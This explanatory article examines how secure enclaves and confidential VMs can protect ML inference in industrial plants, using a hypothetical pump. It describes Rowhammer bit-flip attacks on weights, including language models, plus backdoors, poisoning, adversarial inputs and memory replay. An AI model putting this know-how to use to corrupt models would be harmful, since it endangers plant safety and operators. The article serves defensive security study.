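# Secure enclaves for protecting machine-learning inference from tampering in industrial systems

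## What are enclaves, and what does machine learning do in a plant?

A secure enclave is a region of a processor's memory that the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read or alter. The processor can also issue signed evidence of which program is running inside, which a remote user can check before relying on the output. Chip makers have promoted enclaves mainly as a way to keep data secret on rented cloud computers. In factories, power grids and water systems, the larger concern is often integrity, meaning that nobody has altered code, data or results without authorization. A wrong number from a machine-learning model there can stop a pump or keep it running at the wrong time.

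The general term for a hardware-isolated space of this kind is trusted execution environment (TEE). Strictly speaking, an enclave is a TEE that protects part of one application. A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). The literature uses "enclave" more loosely. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can rebuild TEE software from its source code, applies the word to any TEE loaded with a user's code.

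### Inference and weights

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers. Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022), in *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, write it as ŷ = f_θ(x), where x is the input, ŷ is the prediction and θ is the set of adjustable numbers, usually called weights. During training, a computer compares predictions with known answers y, calculates a loss ℓ(y, f_θ(x)) that grows with the error, and adjusts θ in small steps to reduce the loss. In a neural network, f is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function.

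Once the predictions are good enough, the developers freeze the weights θ and install the model. The plant then runs inference, which means feeding new inputs through the same function with the same weights to get predictions. Retraining may replace θ later, but θ should not change between updates.

Inference therefore has integrity when the right f, with the right θ, runs on the right x, and the ŷ that reaches the rest of the plant is the one the computer calculated. Even then, a model can give wrong answers if the plant has changed since training.

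### Advice and action

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with eight partner agencies, sorts the uses of AI by the Purdue model. This long-standing model numbers the layers of a plant from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5.

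Anomaly detection appears at the lower levels of that scheme. A model learns the normal pattern of a signal, such as a motor's current, and flags departures from it. Some modern controllers at level 1 run lightweight models of this kind, while similar models at level 2 work on data from a whole production line and alert its operators. Predictive maintenance belongs at level 3, where a model can use the plant's historian, a database of past sensor readings, to estimate when a machine will need repair. CISA gives a hypothetical example of a generator whose owner wants 30 days' warning of failure and hopes to cut downtime by 25%. The risk recorded for that project, replacing a part too early, is modest.

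Visual inspection uses a camera and an image classifier to find cracked, misprinted or badly assembled products. Load forecasting predicts electricity demand over the coming hours or days so a utility can decide which generators to run. Large language models are mostly used in the business layers, and CISA says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The models most relevant to equipment tampering are therefore predictive models that use sensor data, and many of them are small.

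The effect of a corrupted prediction depends more on what the model's output connects to than on the type of model. An inspection model's output is advisory if it lights a lamp beside the conveyor, but it moves equipment if it is connected to an arm that pushes items off the belt. CISA urges caution with the second arrangement because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It recommends having a human in the loop and a way to fall back on conventional automation.

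Having a human in the loop protects against false alarms, since a technician can touch the machine or read a second instrument before acting. It protects less well against suppressed alarms, because nobody has a particular reason to check a machine that the maintenance model classifies as healthy.

### From the sensor to the cloud

In its 2023 security guide, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the control loop as the basic unit of operational technology (OT). A sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target and works out a correction, and an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor carries it out. Loops repeat at intervals of milliseconds to minutes.

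In much of industry the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that replaced panels of electrical relays from 1968 onwards. *SoK* (López-Morales, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 133 papers on PLC security, describes its scan cycle, in which the PLC reads its inputs, runs its control program and updates its outputs, then begins again. *Execution rules*, a manual page from the manufacturer Rockwell Automation, divides the cycle into eight steps. Besides those three, the controller exchanges variables with other controllers, saves the values it must keep, processes messages and sleeps until the next cycle is due. A typical scan takes 1 to 200 milliseconds, according to Instrumentation Tools' *PLC Processor Scan*, but this is a post on an engineers' forum and so only a rough guide.

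An input that changes just after a PLC's read step has no effect until the next cycle. The cycle time should also stay constant, and if it grows too long, a watchdog timer puts the PLC into a fault mode. A neural network too slow to finish within the cycle therefore has to run elsewhere and send its result to the PLC.

That place is often an edge server, an ordinary computer on or near the site. Supervisory software runs at the level above the PLCs. In a SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition), which suits scattered assets such as pipelines and power lines, a control centre might poll its field devices every 5 or 60 seconds. The levels above that contain site-wide databases, company networks and, in many newer installations, a cloud service. The cloud offers the most computing power, but the network adds delay. Edge servers are closer, but Zobaed and Salehi (2023) point out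 in *Confidential Computing across Edge-to-Cloud for Machine Learning* that they have limited capacity and are physically exposed because they are widely dispersed.

Some parts of this chain are less secure than others. López-Morales and colleagues note that many PLC protocols were designed without strong security features. A "soft PLC" is a program that does a PLC's work on general-purpose hardware, which can be anything from a microcontroller to a cloud server. One such product, CODESYS, supports about a thousand types of device. A soft PLC that runs on a general-purpose operating system inherits that system's weaknesses.

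### An illustrative pump

This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A vibration sensor sits on the bearing housing of a large water pump. Every 100 ms, an edge server runs a neural network on the latest vibration data and sends the PLC a fault score between 0 and 1. In each 10 ms cycle, the PLC reads the score and trips the pump, cutting power to the motor, if the score exceeds 0.9. The PLC therefore tests each score about ten times before the next one arrives.

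Suppose the last layer of the network produces a sum z and converts it to a score by the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The threshold of 0.9 corresponds to z = ln 9, or about 2.2. A damaged bearing that gives z = 3 produces a score of 0.95, and the pump trips. If someone has lowered the constant that the last layer adds to the sum by 1, the same vibration gives z = 2 and a score of 0.88, so the pump keeps running. The PLC's program is unchanged, the sensor works correctly, and 0.88 looks like an ordinary score.

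A false trip stops a healthy pump, and the waterworks loses flow until someone inspects and restarts it. Processes downstream may also have to stop. Repeated false trips frustrate the operators, and one of them is likely to disconnect the model eventually. A missed fault leaves a failing bearing in service until the shaft seizes or a seal bursts. The waterworks may then need a new pump and face a much longer outage, and anyone standing nearby may be injured.

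A missed fault probably costs more than a false trip, but false trips have far more chances to happen. Ten scores a second is 864,000 a day. If only one score in a million were wrongly above 0.9, and the errors were independent, the pump would trip needlessly about six times a week, whereas a bearing might actually fail once in several years. (Real errors tend to cluster, and a careful engineer would require several high scores in a row, but the pump in this example trips on one.) This is why CISA advises owners to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true ones. An attacker can try to cause false trips by pushing scores up, or missed faults by holding them down.

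Many hazardous processes also have a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and actuators and brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. NIST notes that this system is often independent of the ordinary control system. A separate vibration switch on the pump would limit the damage from a suppressed score. It would not prevent a false trip, and it would react only once the vibration was severe, without the early warning that justified using the model.

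### When the operating system is the attacker

On the edge server, the inference program is one process among many. The kernel, the core of the operating system, allocates memory to each process, loads its files and carries its network traffic. The kernel needs this control to do its job, but an intruder who takes over the kernel gains all of it. The intruder can then overwrite the weights in memory, replace the vibration data before the network runs, or change an output of 0.97 to 0.30 on its way to the PLC.

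Most ordinary defences fail here because they run on top of the same kernel. For example, a program might check the weights file at start-up by comparing its hash, or digital fingerprint, with the known value. An intruder who controls the kernel can give the genuine file to the checking program and a different one to the inference program, or edit the copy in memory after the check passes. Antivirus software depends on the kernel for its list of running processes. Encryption protects the weights on disk and the messages on the network, but conventional software has to hold the weights unencrypted in memory while it computes with them. Where several virtual machines share one server, the hypervisor, the software that divides the hardware among them, has the same power over every operating system above it.

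A TEE moves the boundary into the processor, which blocks even the kernel from accessing protected memory. This shrinks the trusted computing base (TCB), which is everything that must be sound for the protection to hold. *They don't care about this* describes the TCB as the processor, the TEE's firmware and the code inside the TEE. The pump's owner no longer has to trust the server's administrators, operating system or remote-maintenance tools, but does have to trust the chip maker. The owner relies on remote attestation, a signed report from the hardware, to establish from a distance which program started.

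Mo and colleagues explain that a TEE runs on the main processor, so it has far more computing power than the separate security chips that preceded it. Neural networks need that power. Zobaed and Salehi write that systems with TEEs stay secure even if their system software is compromised, but this is best read as the design goal, since researchers have found ways around the protection. The design itself also has gaps. The kernel still allocates the enclave's processor time and carries its messages, so an intruder who controls the kernel can keep the enclave from running or interfere with what goes in and out.

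### The families of TEE

Five designs account for most of the work on protected inference, and they differ first of all in what they isolate.

Intel SGX (Software Guard Extensions) isolates part of a program in an enclave, separate from the rest of the program, the operating system and any hypervisor. One machine can run many enclaves. Intel has dropped SGX from its newer desktop and laptop processors.

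Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) isolates a whole virtual machine, called a trust domain. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) explains that the hypervisor still creates and schedules the trust domain, but a digitally signed module running in a special processor mode separates the two.

AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) likewise isolates a virtual machine. According to *Secure User-friendly Blockchain Modular Wallet Design Using Android & OP-TEE* (2025), early SEV only encrypted memory to keep the hypervisor from reading it, and SEV-SNP added checks against unauthorised modification.

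Arm TrustZone, common in phones and embedded devices, splits the entire system into a normal world and a secure world, which has its own trusted operating system. According to *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025), a survey of databases that run in trusted execution environments (TEEs), TrustZone has neither memory encryption nor built-in remote attestation.

Arm CCA (Confidential Compute Architecture) keeps TrustZone's two worlds and adds "realms", which each hold an isolated virtual machine. Production clouds did not yet offer CCA in early 2026, according to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026).

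The choice among them depends largely on how much software the owner is willing to trust. SGX permits the smallest TCB because the enclave contains no operating system, but a developer must separate the inference code from everything else and adapt it to run inside the enclave. With TDX, SEV-SNP or CCA, the pump's owner could move the edge server's existing software into a confidential virtual machine with few changes, but the TCB would then include the guest operating system and all its drivers and network services. An intruder who breaks into the guest through a flaw in one of them is inside the protected boundary and can edit the weights as freely as on an unprotected server.

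## Which ways of tampering with inference can an enclave stop?

On the pump, an enclave covers only the middle of the path from the sensor to the motor, where the model's weights and code are in protected memory. Whether it helps depends on which part of the path the attacker can reach.

### Who could tamper with the pump

Four kinds of attacker cover most cases. A remote intruder with administrator rights has broken into the edge server over the network and controls its kernel. A malicious host, either the company that runs the server or a rogue employee there, has the same control plus physical access. A maintenance contractor visits the site with a laptop, a login and a legitimate reason to open the cabinets. A supplier can alter the model, sensor or PLC before the waterworks receives it.

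PLC attacks already follow similar routes. *SRLR* (Zhou, Sourav and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for detecting altered PLC logic, describes remote attackers who take over the workstation that engineers use to program the controller. Other attackers change the firmware through an SD card or a debugging port, or tamper with the device in the supply chain. These firmware changes are stealthier because they alter the PLC's outputs without leaving a visible trace in its program.

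In *SoK: Attacks on Industrial Control Logic and Formal Verification-Based Defenses*, Sun, Mera and colleagues sort attackers by what they can access: the source code, the compiled program on its way to the PLC, or the running controller and its inputs. An attacker with access only to the inputs can feed the program values that trigger a flaw in its design. Neural networks can be attacked in the same way, and an enclave does not stop an attacker from manipulating the inputs.

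### What SGX assumes

Under the standard SGX threat model, the owner trusts the processor package, including its SGX features, and the code inside the enclave. The owner does not trust the machine's firmware, the memory modules, the bus that connects them to the processor, or any software outside the enclave, including the operating system, hypervisor, drivers and libraries. *AegisDNN*, by Xiang, Wang and colleagues, describes a system that runs selected layers of a neural network inside SGX, and it also treats the GPU as untrusted. If the pump's model sends its calculations to an ordinary GPU, SGX no longer protects the weights sent there.

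The owner has to trust the processor's internal code because it is part of the package. Mo and colleagues also count some BIOS or other firmware in SGX's trusted computing base (TCB), so the boundary between trusted and untrusted firmware is less clear than the usual summary suggests.

The threat model excludes denial of service, because the operating system still decides when the enclave runs. It also excludes side channels, such as timing and memory access patterns, which leak information. The enclave doesn't protect against flaws in its own code either, which is a large exclusion. Mo and colleagues cite a project, SGXRacer, that found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities involving the kernel's scheduler and variables shared within SGX programs.

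The literature is less consistent about physical attacks. Xiang and colleagues say SGX detects tampering with memory chips and the memory bus, while Mo and colleagues place physical attacks outside the usual threat model for TEEs. Part of the difference is that Xiang and colleagues describe early SGX, which had 128 MB of protected memory and checked the integrity of data before using it. Later server processors may not make the same checks. This matters for an edge server in an unstaffed pumping station, where a contractor may be alone with the hardware.

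### The path from sensor to motor

The table follows the pump's data and adds the model's training and the PLC, which are both outside the edge server. "Host" means a malicious cloud or edge host, and "intruder" means a remote intruder with administrator rights. The entries assume that the whole network runs inside the enclave and that the enclave's code is sound.

| What the attacker changes | Example on the pump | Who can do it | What an enclave does |
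|---|---|---|---|
| Model before approval | Training teaches it to score one kind of damage as healthy | Supplier; contractor who retrains it | Nothing |
| Sensor reading | Old, healthy vibration data replaces the live signal | Contractor or supplier at the sensor; intruder or host on the server | Nothing by itself |
| Stored model file | The last layer's constant is 1 lower | Intruder, host or contractor; supplier through an update | Makes the change detectable if the enclave checks the file against an approved hash; does nothing if the owner approved a bad update |
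| Weights in memory | The same change, made after start-up | Intruder or host; contractor with access to the hardware | Prevents direct changes by outside software; protection from physical changes depends on the SGX generation |
| Inference code | An altered instruction skips part of the calculation | Intruder, host or contractor; supplier before delivery | Prevents outside software from changing the running code; attestation makes a changed program detectable at launch, but not a fault already in the approved version |
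| Result | A score of 0.97 becomes 0.30 on its way to the PLC | Intruder or host; contractor on the plant network | Makes the change detectable if the enclave signs the score and the receiver checks it |
| Timing | The score arrives late or never | Intruder, host or contractor; supplier through faulty equipment | Nothing |
| PLC logic or output | The PLC ignores the score or never cuts the power | Intruder who reaches the engineering workstation; contractor; supplier of firmware | Nothing, because the PLC is outside the enclave |

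The enclave cannot stop the kernel from overwriting or deleting the model file on disk, but it can refuse to run a file with the wrong hash. The pump then gets no score instead of a false one. Checking only the signature would be weaker, because an intruder could restore an older model that was genuinely signed.

The score needs similar protection. Mo and colleagues point out that an attacker can fake a prediction after it leaves the TEE and that the recipient would struggle to detect this. A digital signature lets the recipient detect a faked score, but if the enclave signs only the number 0.30, an intruder can save that message and send it again when the bearing fails. The signed message therefore needs a sequence number or time as well as the score, and the PLC or a device in front of it must check this along with the signature.

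Delays can cause the same damage as a false score. If an intruder stops the inference program after the PLC receives a score of 0.10, and the PLC keeps using that score, the pump keeps running. Xiang and colleagues leave denial of service out of their threat model partly because people can easily detect a system that produces no output. For the pump, that reasoning holds only if the PLC checks the age of each score and has a rule for missing ones. The PLC also has its own deadlines, and Sun and colleagues describe attacks that lengthen a PLC's scan cycle by adding loops or many input and output operations to its program.

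### How much damage can one bit do?

On an unprotected server, an intruder with administrator rights can replace the whole model. Attackers with fewer rights may be able to change only a few bits, often through Rowhammer, a physical weakness of memory chips. When a program accesses one row of memory cells rapidly enough, nearby rows leak charge and some of their bits flip, even if those rows hold another program's data.

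Many models store most of their weights as 8-bit integers to save memory, a technique called quantization. The top bit of such an integer counts for −128. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weight that changes from 85 to −43 when that bit flips.

Suppose this weight is in the last layer of the pump's network and multiplies an input of 1, and each integer step is worth 0.02. The flip lowers the sum z by 128 × 0.02, or 2.56. For a damaged bearing, z drops from 3 to 0.44, so the score falls from 0.95 to 0.61 and the pump keeps running. Flipping the lowest bit instead would change z by only 0.02, and the pump would still trip.

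Most random bit flips are harmless. In *DeepHammer* (2020), an 8-bit image classifier, ResNet-20, tolerated random flips well, but very few targeted flips disrupted it considerably. *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) had already introduced progressive bit search, a method for choosing which bits to flip. The search uses gradients, which measure how the loss responds to each weight, to find the most vulnerable bits in each layer. It measures the loss with each layer's chosen bits flipped, keeps the flips that raise the loss most, and repeats. *DeepHammer* limited the search to bits that the attacker's memory hardware could flip.

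Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated Rowhammer on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000. They found eight bits that they could flip and tried four of them on five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. The damage depended on which bit of a weight flipped. In this number format, changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by 65,536. One such flip cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to between 0.02% and 0.08%. Across the five models, average accuracy fell from 71.26% to less than 0.1%, about what random guessing would achieve with 1,000 classes. Flips in the mantissa, which holds the number's significant digits, lowered average accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points.

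These figures are the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, although eight attempts with one of the flips were enough to destroy more than 99% of the original accuracy on average. The attack also required the attacker and victim to share a GPU with error correction turned off, and the team found no flips on two other GPUs, the A100 and RTX 3080. Turning on error correction slowed machine-learning workloads by 3% to 10%. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode assigns a whole GPU to one confidential virtual machine, which blocks the sharing the attack needs. Lin and colleagues left other attacks on that mode for future work.

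An attacker can also change the code instead of the weights, and a check on the weights would not detect this. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the A6000's page tables, which determine what memory each program can use. This gave an ordinary user's program access to all the GPU's memory. They then changed one branch in NVIDIA's cuBLAS mathematics library, and the accuracy of models that used it fell from as much as 80% to 0%.

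The same attack then gained full administrator rights on the host computer, even with the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can access, turned on. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes a related attack, GDDRHammer, that can read and write all the processor's memory but needs the IOMMU to be off. An attacker who starts as an ordinary user can therefore gain the powers of the "intruder" in the table.

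### Secret weights are not enough

Progressive bit search needs the model's weights to calculate gradients. Xiang and colleagues therefore argue that keeping the weights secret helps preserve integrity, because an attacker who cannot read them does not know which bits to target. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty et al., 2026) weakens this argument by presenting an attack that needs only the model's architecture. Other researchers have recovered model architectures through side channels and from compiled model files.

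The CoarseHammer attack exploits the numbers that quantization leaves at high precision. These include biases, the constants that the layers of an image classifier add to their sums. Software often stores biases as 32-bit integers. If one integer step is worth s, flipping bit k changes the bias by s × 2^k.

The pump example shows why this makes targeting easier. The damaged bearing's z of 3 is about 0.8 above the trip threshold. In the 8-bit weight described earlier, only the top two bits can move z by more than that. If the last layer also has a 32-bit bias with a step of 0.0002, 20 of its bits can do so. A flip could raise or lower the score depending on the stored value, so a careless attacker who wants a missed fault might cause a false trip instead.

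Abumandour and colleagues tested ten models, including four language models and a speech-command model with only 22,600 parameters. When they assumed ideal placement of the bit flips, every model fell to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs, and the median successful run needed at most 24 flips. On a real Intel machine with Rowhammer protection in its memory and up-to-date software, the attack cut ResNet50's accuracy from 96% to 21%. It also cut the language models' scores on a multiple-choice test from between 56.5% and 63.3% to 25%, which is chance.

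One defence, limiting the range of values inside the network, did not change the attack's success rate. Another, a "shadow" model, flagged more than 96% of inputs after the attack but could not restore the correct outputs. Such a warning would still be useful for the pump, since the PLC could stop relying on the score.

None of these experiments used vibration data, so their percentages may not apply to the pump. Accuracy is also a misleading measure for a fault detector. Abumandour and colleagues define chance accuracy as the accuracy of always predicting the most common class, which for a pump is "healthy" by far. A damaged model that gave every bearing a low score would be right almost all the time but miss every fault.

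With early SGX, the processor's integrity check should catch a flipped bit before the enclave uses the corrupted weight. The attacker can still cause an outage, but not a believable false score. Ordinary attestation cannot replace this check because it measures the state of the software and does not report memory faults, as Herrmann, Draissi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks*. They propose adding records of memory errors and unusually frequent row accesses to the attestation report. Their prototype reliably separated Rowhammer-like activity from normal use in 20,000 simulated access patterns. They also warn that Rowhammer protections remain incomplete, even in newer DDR5 memory.

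### Bad models and false inputs

Everything so far assumes that the owner approved a sound model, which an enclave does not check. Suppose a supplier trains the pump's network on data that labels one type of bearing damage at one motor speed "healthy". This is data poisoning, and the hidden rule it creates is a backdoor. The network performs normally in the owner's tests unless they include that combination. The owner approves the file, the enclave checks its hash and runs the poisoned model, and the attestation report is correct.

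A hash can show that a file has not changed since approval, but not how its weights were produced. Inspecting the weights helps little because, according to Mo and colleagues, nobody can tell whether a particular weight is uncompromised without repeating the training under the same settings. They describe systems that use a TEE to recheck a sample of the training steps. In one, a trainer who did 90% of the work honestly had only a 1% chance of cheating on the rest undetected. Such checks can expose a supplier who departed from the agreed procedure, but they do not show that the training data was labeled correctly.

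Adversarial inputs can cause errors even when the model's weights and arithmetic are correct. An attacker makes many small changes to the input, each in the direction that moves the output towards a chosen error. Suppose the pump's last layer multiplies 100 inputs by weights with an average size of 0.2. If the attacker can shift each input by 0.05 in the direction that lowers the sum, z falls by 100 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 1. The damaged bearing's score drops from 0.95 to 0.88, just as it did when someone altered the last layer's constant.

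An enclave can make such inputs harder to design by hiding the weights, but the protection is limited. Mo and colleagues note that attackers can also reconstruct a model by submitting many inputs and studying the outputs, and that small models are more exposed to this. If the pump's model had only that last layer, an attacker who could choose the inputs and read exact scores would need 101 well-chosen queries. The attacker can calculate z from each score, and 101 linear equations are enough to find 100 weights and one constant. A real network has more layers and would take more work to reconstruct.

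An intruder can forge the sensor data without knowing anything about the model. From the edge server, they can record an hour of vibration from a healthy pump and feed it to the enclave whenever the real signal looks bad. Signing each reading at the sensor would expose this substitution if the signed message includes a time or sequence number. But a contractor can still loosen the sensor from the bearing housing. The sensor then measures too little vibration and signs the reading correctly, and the enclave calculates a low score from it.

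## How does an enclave protect a model and prove what is running?

An enclave can protect the weights and code that turn a sensor reading into a score, though it can do nothing about a loosened sensor. The waterworks also needs evidence that the protected program is the one it approved, because an intruder who controls the edge server can create enclaves too. With SGX, the processor produces this evidence by hashing the program as the operating system loads it, then locks the program against outside changes.

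### Loading and measuring the program

*Intel SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, is the classic account of the original design. The processor reserves a region of memory for enclaves and blocks access by outside software and by devices such as network cards. This region contains the enclave page cache, which holds the code and data of the machine's enclaves in 4 KB pages.

According to Intel's overview of the enclave life cycle, only the untrusted operating system can run the instructions that build an enclave, while the ordinary application handles entry and exit. ECREATE starts an empty enclave. EADD copies a page from ordinary memory into the enclave page cache, and EEXTEND adds 256 bytes of that page to a running hash, so a full page needs 16 EEXTEND calls. EINIT completes the hash and makes the enclave ready to run. The finished hash, MRENCLAVE, is the enclave's measurement.

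Each step computes a new hash from the previous one, h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i), where H is the hash function and r_i is a record of the latest step. For EEXTEND, according to the technical notes *enclave lifecycle*, the record consists of the instruction's name, the position in the enclave, some padding and the 256 bytes being measured. Changing one byte, moving a page or loading the pages in another order therefore changes MRENCLAVE. The kernel can still load an altered program, but the program's measurement will not match the approved one.

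After EINIT, EADD no longer works on that enclave, so the kernel cannot add its own pages. A later version, SGX 2, allows new pages, but the enclave has to accept each one. Developers can leave a page's contents out of the hash by omitting EEXTEND. Two enclaves that differ only in the contents of such a page have the same measurement, so the pump's inference code has to be in fully measured pages.

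The operating system supplies the enclave's first memory pages, so it can read them. Any secret, such as the key that decrypts the model, therefore has to arrive after the enclave has proved what code it is running.

### Checking each access

The kernel still controls the page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical locations. If two pages hold the weights of a network's first and second layers, a hostile kernel could swap their translations, and the network would read the second layer's weights in place of the first's. Both pages would still decrypt correctly because their contents would not have changed. SGX prevents this with a table called the EPCM, which only the processor can edit. The table records which enclave owns each page and where in the enclave the page belongs, and the processor blocks any translation that doesn't match.

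Control can enter an enclave only through special instructions, at entry points the developer fixed in advance, so an intruder cannot jump past the code that checks the model's hash. But the entry points accept arguments from the untrusted application, and the enclave's code must check them.

An interrupt can force the processor out of the enclave at any time. Before the operating system takes over, the processor saves its registers inside the enclave and replaces them with synthetic values. The operating system therefore cannot alter an unfinished calculation, which later resumes from the saved state. Repeated interrupts can still delay the model's output.

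When protected memory runs short, the operating system can move enclave pages into ordinary memory. SGX encrypts the pages as they leave and checks their integrity and freshness when they return. The freshness check confirms that each page is the latest version written. Without it, the operating system could return an older copy.

### Why old ciphertext can still decrypt

Someone with access to the hardware can also restore old data by fitting an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its socket. The interposer records encrypted data and later writes it back to the same address. Early SGX detects this, but the newer server version does not.

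Server SGX allows up to 1 TiB of enclave memory and encrypts it with AES-XTS. For a block of plaintext P, the ciphertext is

C = E_K(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where E_K is AES encryption with the key K, ⊕ is the bitwise exclusive-or, and T is a value that the processor derives from the address and a second key. T differs between addresses, so ciphertext moved elsewhere decrypts to nonsense. Nothing in the formula changes with time, however, so an old C at its original address decrypts to the old P.

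Suppose the enclave stores the pump's score as a two-digit number at address 5, using a toy cipher that adds a key of 37 and the address, then keeps the last two digits. On Monday the score is 0.10, so the memory holds 10 + 37 + 5 = 52. On Friday the bearing is failing and the score is 0.95, which gives 95 + 37 + 5 = 137, stored as 37. The attacker replaces the stored 37 with Monday's 52, and the enclave decrypts this to 52 − 37 − 5 = 10. It then signs a score of 0.10 with Friday's sequence number, so the PLC's checks all pass.

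Early SGX adds a counter that rises with each write. Monday's score is write number 1, stored as 53, and Friday's is write number 2, stored as 39. If the attacker then puts back 53, the processor subtracts the key, the address and the current counter, and gets 9. With a real cipher, the result would be meaningless. The processor also keeps a keyed checksum, called a tag, for each piece of data. The tag covers the ciphertext, address and counter. Monday's tag does not match Friday's counter, so the processor stops instead of using the data.

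The processor has no room for all the counters, so most of them sit in the same exposed memory as the data. An attacker could restore old copies of the data, tag and counter together. An integrity tree prevents this by protecting each group of counters with a tag that depends on a counter one level up, and so on up to a few counters that never leave the chip. The restored copies fail the check because a counter higher in the tree has changed since they were made.

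The tree grows with the memory it protects. Early SGX protects 128 or 256 MiB, and 128 MiB contains 2²¹ blocks of 64 bytes. With eight members per group, the tree needs seven levels to get from those blocks to a single counter. For 1 TiB, it needs twelve levels to cover 2³⁴ blocks. Real designs stop earlier and keep several counters on the chip. A memory access may still require checks at several levels. Intel later dropped the tree to protect far more memory, and lost the freshness guarantee as a result.

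Server SGX has no tags either. AES works on 16-byte blocks, so flipping one bit of ciphertext scrambles the whole block. If the block contains sixteen 8-bit weights, all sixteen become effectively random. The attacker can no longer flip one chosen bit of a weight, but the model keeps running with damaged weights unless the memory's ordinary error correction catches the change.

Confidential virtual machines make the same trade-off as server SGX. Intel TDX has two integrity modes. In logical integrity mode, one bit per 64-byte block records whether the block belongs to a protected virtual machine. If other software overwrites the block, the bit changes and the virtual machine's next read fails. Cryptographic integrity mode adds a 28-bit tag, so an altered block has about one chance in 268 million of passing. Neither mode has counters, so an old block restored with its old tag still passes.

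AMD SEV-SNP uses a Reverse Map Table, which does for a whole virtual machine roughly what the EPCM does for an enclave. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, write that the hardware raises a fault if the hypervisor substitutes pages, remaps addresses or replays old data. That guarantee applies to software attacks, and it assumes that whoever hosts the machine will not attack it physically.

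| Design | Protected memory | Someone alters ciphertext through the hardware | Someone puts back old ciphertext through the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early SGX | 128 or 256 MiB | Tag check fails | Counter and tree checks fail |
| Server SGX | Up to 1 TiB | Decrypts to nonsense without a warning | Decrypts normally |
| TDX, logical integrity | Whole virtual machine | Decrypts to nonsense without a warning | Decrypts normally |
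| TDX, cryptographic integrity | Whole virtual machine | Tag check fails | Decrypts normally if the old tag returns too |
| SEV-SNP | Whole virtual machine | Decrypts to nonsense without a warning | Decrypts normally |

Trusting the host may be reasonable for a cloud company that can guard its building, but it is harder to justify at the pump's unstaffed station. A small vibration model would fit into early SGX, which has the strongest memory protection of the five but is available only on older processors. On newer hardware, the waterworks also needs locks and tamper seals. The attack is still demanding, since the interposer has to replace the right block after the processor writes it to memory and before it reads it back. The weights are a poor target because they stay the same between updates, whereas scores, sensor data and sequence numbers change constantly.

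### Proving what is running

Remote attestation lets the waterworks check an enclave before trusting it. The verifier, which does the checking, is a key server in the waterworks' own offices. Costan and Devadas outline an exchange that combines attestation with Diffie–Hellman key agreement, which lets two parties create a shared secret over a line that others can read. With the details of SGX filled in, the exchange runs as follows.

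1. The verifier sends a challenge. It contains a nonce, which is a random number for one use only, and a value g^A, where A is a secret number.
2. The enclave picks its own secret number B and calculates g^B. It obtains a report from the processor containing MRENCLAVE and a short field called report data, which the enclave can fill as it likes. The enclave fills it with a hash of the nonce, g^A and g^B.
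3. Only software on the same machine can check that report. A special enclave from Intel, the quoting enclave, checks it and signs it with the machine's attestation key. The signed version is called a quote.
4. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key to Intel. It also checks that the processor has current security updates, that debugging is off, that the report data matches the challenge and that MRENCLAVE has the approved value.
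5. Both sides calculate the same secret key, g^(AB). The verifier uses it to encrypt the model key and sends the result to the enclave.

An eavesdropper who sees g^A and g^B cannot feasibly calculate g^(AB). If an intruder replaced g^B with their own value, the check in step 4 would fail. The nonce must come from the verifier. *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026), a draft on remote attestation procedures, warns that a machine that chooses its own nonce can prepare evidence in advance and present it after its state has changed.

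TDX and SEV-SNP follow similar steps, but they measure the initial image of a whole virtual machine. On AMD hardware, a separate processor on the same chip signs the report.

A valid quote does not show that the program is trustworthy, so the verifier must already know which measurements belong to trustworthy software, as Asad and colleagues note. The measurement is taken at launch, so it does not change if an attacker later exploits a bug in the running code. Attestation also depends on the attestation keys staying secret, and researchers have extracted such keys from both Intel and AMD processors. Costan and Devadas concluded that gaps in the original SGX's guarantees made it unfit for secure remote computation.

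### Binding the model to the proof

MRENCLAVE covers only what the operating system loaded before EINIT. If the pump's enclave starts with the inference code and reads the weights from a file afterwards, the measurement is the same for the approved model and for the one whose last-layer constant is 1 lower. The verifier would receive a genuine quote with the expected value in both cases.

The developer could put the weights in the initial pages. For a 4 MiB model, this adds 1,024 pages and 16,384 EEXTEND calls. The measurement would change with every retraining, so the waterworks would have to approve a new value each time. The operating system could also read the weights as it loaded them. This approach suits a model that rarely changes and does not need to be secret.

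Most plants would probably do better to keep the enclave code fixed and check the model separately. The verifier releases the model key only to an enclave with the expected MRENCLAVE, and sends the approved model's version number and hash with the key. The enclave decrypts the model file, checks its version and hash against these values, and starts inference only if both match. MRENCLAVE then protects the model indirectly, by showing that the code that makes these checks is present and unaltered.

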